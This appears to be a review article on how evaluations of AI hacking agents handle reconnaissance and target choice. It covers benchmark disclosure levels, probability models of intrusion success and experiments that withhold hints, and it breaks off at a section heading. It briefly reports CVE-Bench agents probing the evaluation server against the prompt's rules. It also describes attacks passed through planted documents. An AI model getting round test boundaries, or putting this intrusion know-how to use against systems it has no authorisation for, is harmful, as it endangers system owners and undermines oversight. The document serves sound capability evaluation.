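# Reconnaissance and target choice in evaluations of AI intrusion agents

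## What an intruder must find out and decide before attacking

An AI intrusion agent is a language model equipped with hacking tools and set to break into computer systems. Software called a scaffold gives the model those tools, a memory, and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test such agents to learn how much they could help an attacker. The agents could also help defenders, who already pay penetration testers to attack their systems. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) that these testers imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's defences.

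Reconnaissance means finding out which hosts, services and weaknesses a network has before attacking them. Hosts are the individual computers, and services are the programs on them that answer requests from other machines, such as a web server or a database. Target choice means deciding which organisation, host, service or data to go after, and in what order. Most designers of tests for AI agents settle much of this beforehand by naming the system to attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) concluded that evaluators focus heavily on exploiting weaknesses and too little on reconnaissance, although models show significant potential there.

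### The stages of an intrusion

The best-known account of how an intrusion unfolds is *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It borrows the military term "kill chain" and divides an intrusion into seven stages. The first is reconnaissance. In the second, weaponization, the intruder packages malicious code with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Delivery carries the package to the victim, for instance as an email attachment, and exploitation sets the code running. Installation leaves a lasting way back in, and command and control opens a channel through which the intruder directs the machine. In the last stage, "actions on objectives", the intruder does what they broke in to do, which is usually to steal data but sometimes only to use the first machine to reach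 others.

Hutchins and colleagues define reconnaissance as "research, identification and selection of targets", which combines finding targets and choosing among them in a single stage. This is reasonable for defenders, who see little of either. But the difference matters when testing an agent, because an agent can list every machine on a network correctly and then spend all its time on the wrong one.

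GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, gives company boards a shorter version in the UK government's *Common Cyber Attacks* (2015), with four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The guide adds that a persistent attacker may repeat the stages, which is easy to miss in a chain that shows reconnaissance only once, at the start. NIST's diagram of a penetration test has an arrow from attack back to discovery. A successful exploit often gives the tester only limited access, but the tester also learns something about the network and can use the first machine to reach others that are inaccessible from outside.

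Working access to a first machine is called a foothold, and moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. Each compromised machine can reveal new hosts. The intruder then has to search and choose again, from a different set of candidates and usually with better information.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, has separate entries for reconnaissance before and after the break-in, in the plain sense of finding out what exists before attacking it. It groups techniques by "tactic", the attacker's reason for an action. The October 2026 release, described in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics for company networks. (Older descriptions give 14, because the MITRE ATT&CK team split "defense evasion" in two in April 2026.) Under the tactic it calls reconnaissance, attackers gather information about an organisation, its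 staff and its infrastructure, which they can use to plan the break-in and to set priorities for what to do afterwards. Under discovery, they look around the network once they are inside, to orient themselves "before deciding how to act".

### Four choices under one name

People who write about "target selection" may mean any of four decisions, and an intruder makes them on different grounds.

An intruder must decide which organisation to attack. The UK government guide distinguishes targeted attacks, in which the attacker has a specific interest in the victim or is paid by a client to attack it, from un-targeted ones, in which the attacker goes after as many devices or users as possible, regardless of whose they are. An un-targeted attacker starts with a weakness, scans wide stretches of the internet for machines that have it, and learns afterwards who the victims are.

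Even in a targeted attack, the first organisation an intruder hits may not be the one they want. The guide describes an espionage campaign against British energy companies in which the attackers noticed that a single web design firm hosted the websites of several of them. Having already chosen the industry, the attackers made a separate decision to target this supplier. They compromised the firm's server and used it to infect visitors from the energy sector. Security monitoring caught the infection before it affected the businesses the attackers were after.

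Inside an organisation's network, the intruder must decide which host to attack. NIST describes an outside tester who finds the hosts reachable from the internet, tries to compromise one, and uses it to get at the rest. A host can be worth attacking because it is weak, because it holds something valuable, or because it connects to a machine that does, and these are often different hosts.

The intruder must then decide which service or weakness to attack on a given host. Testers check what they find running against public databases of known flaws, and if one flaw is unusable they try another. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on testing penetration-testing agents, criticizes existing benchmarks because many of their targets contain only one relevant flaw or one narrow route in, so an agent never has to weigh several openings and decide how to proceed.

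Once the intruder has access, it must still decide which data or systems are worth reaching. A company's file server may hold millions of documents, of which a spy wants forty. Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, list picking out sensitive documents in large data stores among the uses of AI in the final stage of an attack. This takes some understanding of what the organisation does and what the attacker is after, and skill at exploiting software helps little.

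Evidence that an agent can make one of these choices well does not show that it can make the others. An agent that reliably spots the one vulnerable service among several on a host may not be able to tell a payroll server from a print server, and an agent that finds the most valuable data in a company may not be able to choose which company to attack. Different parties may also make these decisions. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, human operators picked the organisations and left much of the work inside them to an AI model.

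*SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), a survey of 21 works on AI security agents, offers a five-level scale for reconnaissance. At the lowest level, an agent lists the target's assets. At the next three levels, it identifies the technologies and services on them, maps the points where an outsider can interact with them, and works out what each is for in the business. It ranks the likely, high-impact routes of attack only at the top level. The scale covers only assets that are already "in-scope", so even a top score doesn't show how the agent would choose between organisations.

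The survey also suggests that reconnaissance and exploitation may draw on different abilities. In reconnaissance, the stronger systems had a broad set of tools and kept track of what they had already seen, while deep reflection contributed little. Learning from errors mattered more in exploitation. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it comes from about half a dozen leading systems per stage, which the surveyors scored themselves.

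### What a tester decides in advance

A professional penetration test begins with an agreement on scope, the set of systems that the tester may attack. NIST advises testers to check that every public address on the list belongs to the client before they touch anything. Criminals are not limited by any such agreement. The agreement also means that the client chooses the organisation to be attacked in ordinary penetration testing, so an agent in a benchmark modelled on such a test knows which organisation to attack, even if it knows little else.

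The scope of a test can also serve as a hint, which is any advance information that narrows the search, such as an address, an entry point, or just the fact that a flaw exists. An address range, for example, both sets what may be attacked and narrows the search. NIST's outside testers receive the target addresses or address ranges and no other real information about the target. The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) starts from a similar position, with the address of an entry point or of the subnet (a block of neighbouring addresses) that contains it, and no map of the network behind it. At the other extreme, a task description can state the service, its version and how to exploit it.

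The most common format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, long used to train human hackers, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that retrieving a string is a poor substitute for controlling the machine, which is what a penetration tester wants. They add that tasks with flags also tend to include hints in the instructions and a host that runs only one service, the vulnerable one. Many CTF tasks are single-target tasks, in which the evaluator names one system and asks the agent to break into it, but a single-target task need not use a flag.

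A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network of several machines built for attack and defence exercises. It can let an agent move laterally, and so choose between hosts, but how much choice the agent has depends on which machines the builders include. If every machine is a step on the planned route, the agent can hardly choose a wrong one.

Adding benign services or decoys makes it possible for an agent to choose the wrong target. A benign service is a background service with no planted weakness. Mai and colleagues put up to seven of these next to the one vulnerable service on a host to create what they call "noise". A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system that a defender deploys to attract, delay or observe an attacker. Hutchins and colleagues list it among the defender's means of deceiving an intruder who is already inside. A benign service wastes the agent's time if the agent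 happens to investigate it. Because a decoy is meant to be chosen, it can do the most harm to an agent that follows obvious signs of value or weakness.

### Success as a product of three probabilities

Hutchins and colleagues speak of a chain because a failure at any one stage stops the whole attack. The same reasoning gives a simple formula. Suppose an intruder wants one particular target and succeeds only by finding it, choosing to attack it, and breaking in. Then

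P(success) = P(target found) × P(target chosen, given found) × P(break-in, given chosen).

This holds even if the three events are not independent, since each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A single-target task gives the agent a target that somebody else has found and chosen, so the probabilities of finding and choosing a target are both 1, and the score measures only the chance of a break-in.

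An invented example shows how much target choice can matter. A network has 50 hosts, one of which holds the data the intruder wants. The agent sees all 50 but has time to attack only 20. When a tester names the right host, the agent breaks into it 80% of the time. If the agent instead picks 20 hosts at random, the right one is among them with probability 20/50, or 0.4, so the agent succeeds 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

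Between 32% and 80%, everything depends on how well the agent chooses. Say it can recognise some of the 49 irrelevant hosts for what they are, never discards the right one by mistake, and picks at random from what is left:

| Hosts the agent correctly rules out | Hosts left | Chance that the right host is among the 20 attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% | 32% |
| 10 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
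| 20 | 30 | 67% | 53% |
| 25 | 25 | 80% | 64% |
| 30 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

The agent can reach the full 80% by ruling out 30 wrong hosts, without identifying the right one. Better hacking cannot make up for choosing at random, because even an agent that broke into every host it attacked would succeed only 40% of the time.

An agent can also do worse than random choice. Suppose 15 of the 50 hosts are decoys, attractive enough that the agent attacks all of them first. It then has five attempts left for the other 35 hosts, so its chance of attacking the right one falls to one in seven, and its success rate drops to about 11%.

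If the agent's scan misses 10 hosts at random, it finds the right one with probability 0.8. An agent that picks targets at random still succeeds 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8), because its 20 attempts now cover half of a smaller list. An agent that always chooses correctly among the hosts it sees drops from 80% to 64%. Testing only agents that choose poorly could therefore make thorough reconnaissance look worthless.

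All of this describes a single round, and an intruder who needs several footholds faces the same problem at each one. If the only route to the data runs through three machines, and the agent breaks into each machine it picks with probability 0.8, an agent that is given the route reaches the data 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. If the agent must also pick the right machine at each step, and does so 60% of the time, its chance of success falls to 0.48 per step and 11% over the whole route. Having to choose targets may reduce a real intruder's success by less than this, because real intruders can often try again or find another route, but failed attempts can also alert the defenders and make the reduction larger.

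The 80% figure may fall when an agent faces an open network instead of a named host. An agent told that a host is breakable has reason to persist after a failed attempt. Without that information, it may give up on the right host. Searching also uses up time and memory. When Mai and colleagues ran earlier agents without the usual hints, some got lost in the mass of information their exploration had produced.

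## What benchmark tasks tell the agent in advance

Evaluators decide how much of an intrusion to test when they write the agent's instructions. A single sentence in a prompt can save the agent hours of searching. Papers that introduce benchmarks usually describe these instructions, and some print them in full, so readers can check how much of the reconnaissance and target choice the evaluators did themselves.

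### A scale of disclosure

The table runs from tests that disclose the most to tests that disclose the least.

| What the evaluator discloses | What the agent must still find or decide |
|---|---|
| A flaw and an input that triggers it | How to turn the flaw into an attack |
| The flawed program, usually as source code | How to reach and trigger the flaw, and sometimes where it is |
| The address of one host or service | What weakness it has and how to exploit it |
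| A range of addresses | Which hosts exist, which of them to attack, and how |
| Only an organisation or an objective | Which systems are relevant, and everything else |

A benchmark's place on the scale is approximate because evaluators often combine rows, for example by giving the agent both a host's address and the source code of the program running on it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tells the agent almost everything in advance. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known V8 flaws but provides no triggering input. The agent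 gets a description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it, and must work out from these how to reach the flawed code.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) gives the agent a flawed program's source code and a description of the bug. The agent must find an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) criticizes the vast majority of benchmarks for giving the agent the vulnerable code in read-only form. Its own tasks are more realistic because they put the agent in the environment where developers build the program, but the evaluators still choose the program.

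*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. In its sample task, the target is a login page protected by one-time passwords. The prompt contains the target's host name and port (the number that identifies a service on a host), and the agent also receives the server's source code. The evaluators can also split a task into guiding questions. The first question in the sample is which file contains the account credentials, so the agent learns that one of the files does.

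*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent the address and port of a web application with a critical flaw. Each of its 40 tasks has two versions. The "one-day" version adds the published description of the flaw, which an attacker would have shortly after its disclosure. The "zero-day" version gives no information about the flaw, but the prompt still lists eight acceptable kinds of attack, the name of the database table to steal and the administrator's username, so the agent doesn't have to work out which data or account is valuable. The rules forbid attacks on any other site or port. One agent tended to scan all the ports on the target, which Zhu and colleagues count as a failure of understanding because the prompt had already given the right one. For an intruder without that information, a port scan would be a sensible first step.

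Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, sells a testing platform called AI Range, which had thousands of targets at launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company's first published evaluation, described in *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), used ten web challenges. The agent starts work "upon receiving a target", and its reconnaissance consists of scanning that target. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student pilot at Stanford, gives the agent slightly less information. It names one host and puts all its services in scope but withholds the port numbers, so the agent must find the services and decide which to examine.

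Fewer tests fall in the last two rows. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* belongs partly in the fourth, since its agent may start with only a block of addresses. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to the fifth. It includes nine tasks that send agents to the real websites of organisations such as JFK Airport and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. But each task names a feature of the site, such as the form for booking parking, and the evaluators never let the agent exploit anything. They measure whether the agent refuses to probe a site without authorisation. None of these benchmarks gives an agent only an organisation's name and scores its ability to find a way in.

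### The implicit hint

An agent told to break into a system can infer that a way in exists. Some evaluators make this almost explicit. In CVE-Bench's zero-day prompt, Zhu and colleagues instructed agents, "Do not stop until you have performed one of the following attacks". They also told one of their three agents to stop only once the grader confirmed success, and that "There is no task that you cannot do". Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution to every Cybench task to make sure it was solvable. The agent doesn't see the solution, but a model that recognises a capture-the-flag exercise has good reason to assume that one exists.

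An agent that is told which host is vulnerable doesn't have to decide when to give up on a target, as every real intruder must. Suppose that exactly one of ten hosts is vulnerable, and that each hour spent attacking it gives an agent a 50% chance of getting in, regardless of earlier failures. If an evaluator names that host, the agent should keep trying, because a failed hour is just bad luck. Its chance of getting in within five hours is about 97%.

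If the agent isn't told which host is vulnerable, a failed hour is also evidence that it is attacking the wrong one. The probability that the host it just tried is vulnerable falls from 10% to about 5%, while the probability for each of the other nine rises slightly, so the agent should move on. With ten hours in total, an agent that spends one hour on each host succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 19% for an agent that spends five hours on each of two hosts. Both could score 97% on the single-target version of the test, where there are no other hosts to spend the time on.

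An agent must also recognise when it has succeeded, and many evaluators help with this. Hack The Box's agent has a tool that immediately checks whether a flag is correct. Without reliable confirmation, agents make mistakes. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and found that eight reported a false flag on at least one challenge, sometimes ending the attack early as a result.

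ExploitGym is a partial exception to the implicit hint that a task can be solved. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the agent has to judge whether to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, out of the two hours allowed, and solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 spent an average of 67 minutes and solved 15. This suggests that Opus 4.7 gave up too easily, but nobody can say how often it was wrong without knowing which flaws are exploitable.

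### The presumption of guilt

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, criticise capture-the-flag benchmarks for working under a "presumption of guilt", meaning that evaluators send the agent to a machine already known to be vulnerable. They argue that real attackers may not know how a network is laid out, whether a given host has a flaw, or how many flaws there are and of what kind. They therefore place vulnerable hosts among fully patched ones and do not disclose the number of flaws. They keep the presumption in their 17 simplest tasks, each of which has a single vulnerable host.

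The criticism covers two separate problems. The agent knows that its target is vulnerable, and the environment contains no machines that aren't. Fixing one does not fix the other. If evaluators don't mention flaws but make every host vulnerable, an agent that attacks the first machine it sees has still made an acceptable choice. If they add twenty patched hosts but name the vulnerable one, the agent can ignore the rest.

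When every target has a flaw, the benchmark also can't measure false alarms. An agent that always suspects a flaw is always right, so the evaluator can't tell it from an agent that can distinguish flawed systems from sound ones. Requiring proof of a break-in stops the agent from getting credit for a false report, but it doesn't show how much time the agent would waste on sound systems.

### Why evaluators name the target

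Evaluators have good reason to accept these limits, because a named target makes a test easier to repeat. Hack The Box gave ten models ten attempts each at the same challenges, with a fresh copy of the target every time. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every piece of supporting software, because a later change could make a flaw behave differently or disappear. Letting an agent search for its own target makes repetition harder, even when the environment stays the same. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out that small early differences between an agent's runs can grow into very different outcomes. If the agent picks a different host after the first scan in each of two runs, it is soon attempting a different task in each.

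Single-target tests are also easier to grade automatically. A program can check whether an agent has retrieved a flag, crashed a server or changed a database. It is much harder to automate grading of whether the agent was right to attack the mail server first, since that depends on what the agent knew at the time. Liu and colleagues kept flags in PACEbench for this reason, even in the tasks that require a search.

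Naming the target also isolates the skill of exploitation. Peng and colleagues found that in about 57% of runs of one challenge based on a published flaw, the agent identified the right flaw but failed to build a working attack. An evaluator who saw only the failures could easily have blamed reconnaissance. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 measurable achievements, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code. In May 2026 they reported that the public models routinely crashed V8, but that only GPT-5.5 ever seized control of the program, and on a single flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, got as far as running arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws. If the agents had first needed to find a vulnerable browser on a network, failed searches might have hidden some of this difference.

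Time and money also matter. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of human work to set up each flaw and reproduce an attack on it. Wang and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym cost about $35 per task, or about $31,000 for one attempt at all 898 tasks. An evaluator who wants the agent to search must also build the hosts it will search and pay for the time it spends on them.

Finally, a fixed target makes an agent easier to contain. Wang and colleagues block all outside connections except a short list needed to install software. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider testing agents on live systems, which would keep the tasks up to date, but warn that it sacrifices safety and comparability. They also argue that evaluators should rely on technical barriers, because an agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find some in the test itself. The CVE-Bench agents sometimes spent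 time analysing the evaluation server, although the prompt had forbidden attacks on it.

### What a single-target score shows

A high score on a single-target test is good evidence that an agent can exploit flaws of the kind tested once somebody has pointed it at them. This is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which flaw to patch first, where a defender wants to know whether an attacker could exploit a particular flaw. The score is also informative about untargeted attacks, because conventional scanning tools can do much of the search for machines with a known flaw, and about attacks in which human operators choose the target and leave the break-in to the agent.

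The score does not measure how often the agent would get into an organisation's network by itself. It is not an upper limit either, because an intruder who is free to choose can look for something easier than the evaluator's target. ExploitGym provides unusually clear evidence of this. Wang and colleagues count a success only if the agent used the flaw it was given, whereas a real intruder would count any captured flag. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which 120 counted. In the cases that did not count, the agent had most often found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it.

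Something similar happened in CVE-Bench, where one agent, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description of the flaw than with it. Zhu and colleagues found that when AutoGPT had to search for a flaw, it sometimes found an easier one than they had intended. The benchmark gives no reliable estimate of how much the description helps in general. The paper's results section gives best success rates of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original best results as 10% and 12.5%, and notes that a later audit found problems with the evaluation.

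### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues instead started with real attacks, asking which parts take a lot of resources and whether AI could reduce the resources needed. Their roughly 12,000 records of attempted misuse include the use of Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from over 20 countries. During reconnaissance, these groups had used AI to research published flaws and their targets' infrastructure and staff. The researchers used these records and databases of past incidents to select seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware.

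To estimate costs, the researchers chose 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take a colleague of median skill without AI tools. Each expert assessed two attacks, and a second expert reviewed or commented on every estimate. The researchers converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

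| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 of 13 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

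(One attack, on the software company SolarWinds, accounts for most of the cost of actions on objectives. Without it the average is $16,500. The paper describes the averages as covering only the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but the shares add up to about 100%, so they probably cover all 13.)

Reconnaissance was thus the second most common bottleneck, and its share was about twice that of exploitation. Benchmarks such as ExploitGym still test a substantial part of an attack, because developing an exploit belongs largely to weaponization, the phase with the largest share. The estimates are rough, since they rest on one or two people's judgement of each attack, and all the experts worked for the same company. The researchers did not estimate target choice separately. They mention it only in their list of difficulties for attacks that use previously unknown flaws, where the attacker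 must choose the victims on whom such a flaw will have the greatest effect.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded on 11% of reconnaissance challenges, which included searching public sources, exploring networks and deciding which information mattered. Its success rate was 6% on exploitation and 40% on operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible. The model is now far behind the best, so the test's design matters more than the scores. Even in this test, the evaluators gave the agent a goal and details of its environment.

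They judged that existing evaluations neglected reconnaissance, evading detection, and persistence (keeping access once inside). They also objected that many tests use a single target, whereas a real attacker would face a complex company network. They based these judgments on an expert reading of earlier work and did not count how many tests covered each phase.

### Whether reviews from 2026 still find the gap

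Reviews published in 2026 give only indirect support for that judgement. Peng and colleagues sort penetration-testing benchmarks into five types, two of which, multi-host networks and single-phase tests, leave room for reconnaissance. They cover only "black-box" testing, in which the tester knows nothing about the target's internal workings but may still be given its address. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a broader survey, lists deciding what to scan first as one way AI agents can help with reconnaissance, but it does not measure how well they choose.

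Critics of benchmarks have often had concerns other than reconnaissance and target choice. Abdelnabi and colleagues name three main weaknesses: agents can attack the benchmark itself, its tasks go out of date, and an agent's behaviour is unpredictable from run to run. *From Controlled to the Wild* makes the most direct complaint from 2026, about targets with only one relevant flaw or route in.

The way evaluators grade agents may partly explain why the gap is hard to see. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* observes that researchers outside security have begun to grade an agent's individual steps, while security evaluators still grade outcomes. Under outcome grading, an agent that picks the right host and fails to break in gets the same score as one that picks the wrong host.

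## Experiments that withhold hints from the agent

To measure how much a hint helps, an evaluator can give an agent the same task twice, with and without the hint. Comparing scores from two different benchmarks doesn't work, because the targets, agents and scoring rules differ too. In such paired experiments, agents succeed much less often without hints. But most of the withheld hints were about the flaw to exploit, and few were about which system to attack.

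### AutoPenBench

*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) introduced 33 penetration-testing tasks that other researchers later reused in an experiment that withheld hints. Twenty-two are typical security-course exercises, and 11 use flaws in real software that were disclosed between 2014 and 2024. The agent has its own machine on a virtual network, where it must find a vulnerable machine, break in and retrieve a flag.

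The instructions often include hints as well as the goal. For one task, they give the address range to search, a username and password for the vulnerable service, the location of the flag file, and the tool in which to look for an exploit.

Gioacchini and colleagues divided each task into stages to see where agents failed. They had GPT-4o compare the agent's log with a list of intermediate steps, then corrected GPT-4o's mistakes by hand. Their autonomous agent, which also ran on GPT-4o, solved seven of the 33 tasks (21%), including only one of the 11 that involved flaws in real software.

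The agent completed target discovery, finding the machine's address and active services, in all 11 of those tasks. It completed the next stage, which the researchers call reconnaissance, in only six (55%). In this stage, the agent had to identify the vulnerable application, but it tended to rely on what a network scanner reported instead of interacting with the service itself. A scanner may report only a web server, for example, when the flaw is in an application that runs on it. Once the agent had identified the application, it picked the right exploit in five of the six tasks.

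The network contained no benign services to distract the agent, so the perfect score for target discovery is weak evidence of how well it chooses targets. The 55% result is more informative, and it comes from an agent that already had the benchmark's hints.

In a second version, a person gave the agent one sub-task at a time and chose the next after reading its report. Success on the 11 tasks rose from 9% to 73%, and the agent identified the flaw in all of them. The sub-tasks served as hints, but the experiment doesn't isolate their value, because the person also pointed out mistakes and the agent cleared its memory after every sub-task, which kept irrelevant text out of its prompt.

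### The same targets with shorter instructions

In September 2025, Mai and colleagues reran all 33 tasks with instructions that contained only the address range and the goal of getting the flag. They compared their own system, TermiAgent, with VulnBot, an earlier system that divides a penetration test among several cooperating agents. Each system had five attempts at every target, and a target counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

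| Agent | Model | Targets solved with the original instructions | Targets solved with the shorter instructions | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent | DeepSeek-V3 | 15 | 8 | 47% |
| TermiAgent | Qwen3-30B | 15 | 10 | 33% |
| VulnBot | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| VulnBot | Qwen3-30B | 7 | 2 | 71% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that VulnBot's design requires the hints, while TermiAgent still performs well without them. The percentages support this, but the two agents lost almost the same number of targets (seven and five for TermiAgent, six and five for VulnBot). VulnBot lost a larger share mainly because it had solved fewer targets with the hints.

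Counting the best of five attempts also distorts the value of a hint. If a hint raises an agent's chance of success in a single attempt from 30% to 60%, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rises only from 83% to 99%. On a harder target, where the hint raises the single-attempt chance from 2% to 10%, the five-attempt chance rises from 10% to 41%. So the drop from 15 targets to 8 doesn't mean that a single attempt became half as likely to succeed.

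The experiment doesn't measure how much it helps an agent to know the target's address. In the pair of instructions that the researchers print, both versions give the same address range, so the agent had to find the machine in either case. The shorter version leaves out the password, the location of the flag and the advice about tools. Some of this information has little to do with reconnaissance. An agent without the password may have to guess it, and one that doesn't know where the flag is has to search the machine after breaking in. Because the researchers removed all these hints together, the results don't show which mattered most.

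### What it is worth to know the flaw

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated two reasons an agent might fail a test. The agent may be unable to exploit a flaw, or it may never have identified the flaw.

The researchers set up 70 targets with published web vulnerabilities, each in its own isolated environment. In the first phase, the agent examines a target and must name the flaw by its CVE identifier, its number in a public catalogue. If the agent gets this wrong, the evaluators add the correct identifier to its prompt. In the second phase, the agent tries to exploit the flaw.

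The first score, recall, is the number of flaws the agent named correctly divided by the number of targets. The second, the success rate, is the number of flaws it exploited divided by the number of targets that reached the second phase. In the published results, every target reached the second phase because the evaluators helped the agent past any failure in the first.

The researchers also ran the agents with and without a knowledge base of tested exploit templates. They compared five open-source agents on 50 of the targets, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

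| Agent | Recall without the knowledge base | Success without it | Recall with the knowledge base | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Most of the "substantial capability gap" that the study reports as its main finding disappears when agents are compared under equal conditions. The reported gap is between success of up to 90% with accurate information about the flaw and recall of about 50% when agents search for themselves, but the 90% comes from an agent with the knowledge base and the 50% from agents without it. Without the knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI's success rate was 12 points above its recall, and the other four agents' success rates were at most two points above theirs. With it, no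 agent's success rate exceeded its recall. Yu and colleagues also ran two of the agents on all 70 targets, with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and recall was higher than success in all four combinations when the agents had the knowledge base.

Even under equal conditions, the difference between an agent's scores for naming and exploiting flaws doesn't measure the value of the hint, because an agent may name a flaw correctly but fail to exploit it, or exploit a flaw it couldn't name. Without the knowledge base, CyberStrikeAI scored 58% on both tasks, but the 29 flaws it named may not be the same 29 it exploited, so the hint may still have helped it in many cases.

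A less prominent result answers the question better. Without the knowledge base, Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once it had the identifier. They report this number with the results of the five agents, which made 250 runs in that condition. If all 51 cases come from those runs, the following estimate is possible:

- The agents exploited 142 flaws in total, or 57%.
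- In 91 of these cases (36% of all runs), the agent had identified the flaw by itself.
- The identifier therefore raised success by at most 20 percentage points.

The hint may have helped less than this, because an agent that couldn't name a flaw might still have found a way to exploit it by chance. To test this, the researchers would have needed to let some agents continue without help after failing the first phase.

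The same figures show that flaws that were harder to identify were also harder to exploit. Agents exploited the flaw in 91 of the 134 cases (68%) where they named it correctly, and in 51 of the 116 (44%) where they needed the hint. Multiplying the average recall by the average success rate therefore gives too low an estimate of how often agents both identified and exploited the flaw, 30% of runs instead of the actual 36%.

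Yu and colleagues attribute reconnaissance failures mainly to the output of scanning tools. Agents lost track of their task in long, irregular logs and missed the details that pointed to the flaw. Exploitation errors had other causes, such as malformed attack inputs. Agents that were better at finding flaws were not always better at exploiting them. When CyberStrikeAI was run with the knowledge base on all 70 targets, switching from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5 raised recall slightly but lowered success from 77% to 64%. Judging from the logs, long error messages seem to have distracted GPT-5.

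The knowledge base raised recall by 28 to 40 points, which suggests that the agents had often collected the evidence they needed without recognising what it meant. But a knowledge base that covers the tested flaws is also a hint, because it shortens the list of flaws to consider. An intruder facing a previously unknown flaw would have no such list. The researchers propose testing this case by telling the agent only which part of the application is vulnerable and the general category of flaw.

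Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, allow a more direct comparison. Their benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench, contains 72 published vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. They tested a system in which one agent searches the source code for a route of attack and another tries it out on the running software. Both used OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex. The benchmark has three modes:

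| Mode | What the system receives | Result, averaged over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | The source code | Found the intended route in 71.8% of tasks |
| Exploitation only | The running software and a description of the flaw | Carried out the attack in 88.0% |
| End to end | The source code and the running software, without a description | Found the route and carried out the attack in 59.3% |

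The last two modes use the same tasks, and in both a separate program checks whether the attack worked, so the description of the flaw raised the score by about 29 points. In one end-to-end run that Liang and colleagues examined closely, the system failed 29 tasks. In 20 of these it never found the intended route, and in the other nine it found the route but couldn't use it.

The description raised success by 32 points when an attacker could reach the flaw directly, for example through a request to the software. It raised success by only 13 points when the attack had to pass through outside data that the software would read later, such as a document. There were 13 tasks of the second kind, so this difference could easily be chance. Still, a description alone does not make the software read the planted document, and the system failed more than a quarter of these tasks even with a description.

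This benchmark is further from a real intrusion than the web tests, because most intruders don't have their target's source code. Liang and colleagues designed it for developers and auditors who want to check software before release.

### Hints about where to attack
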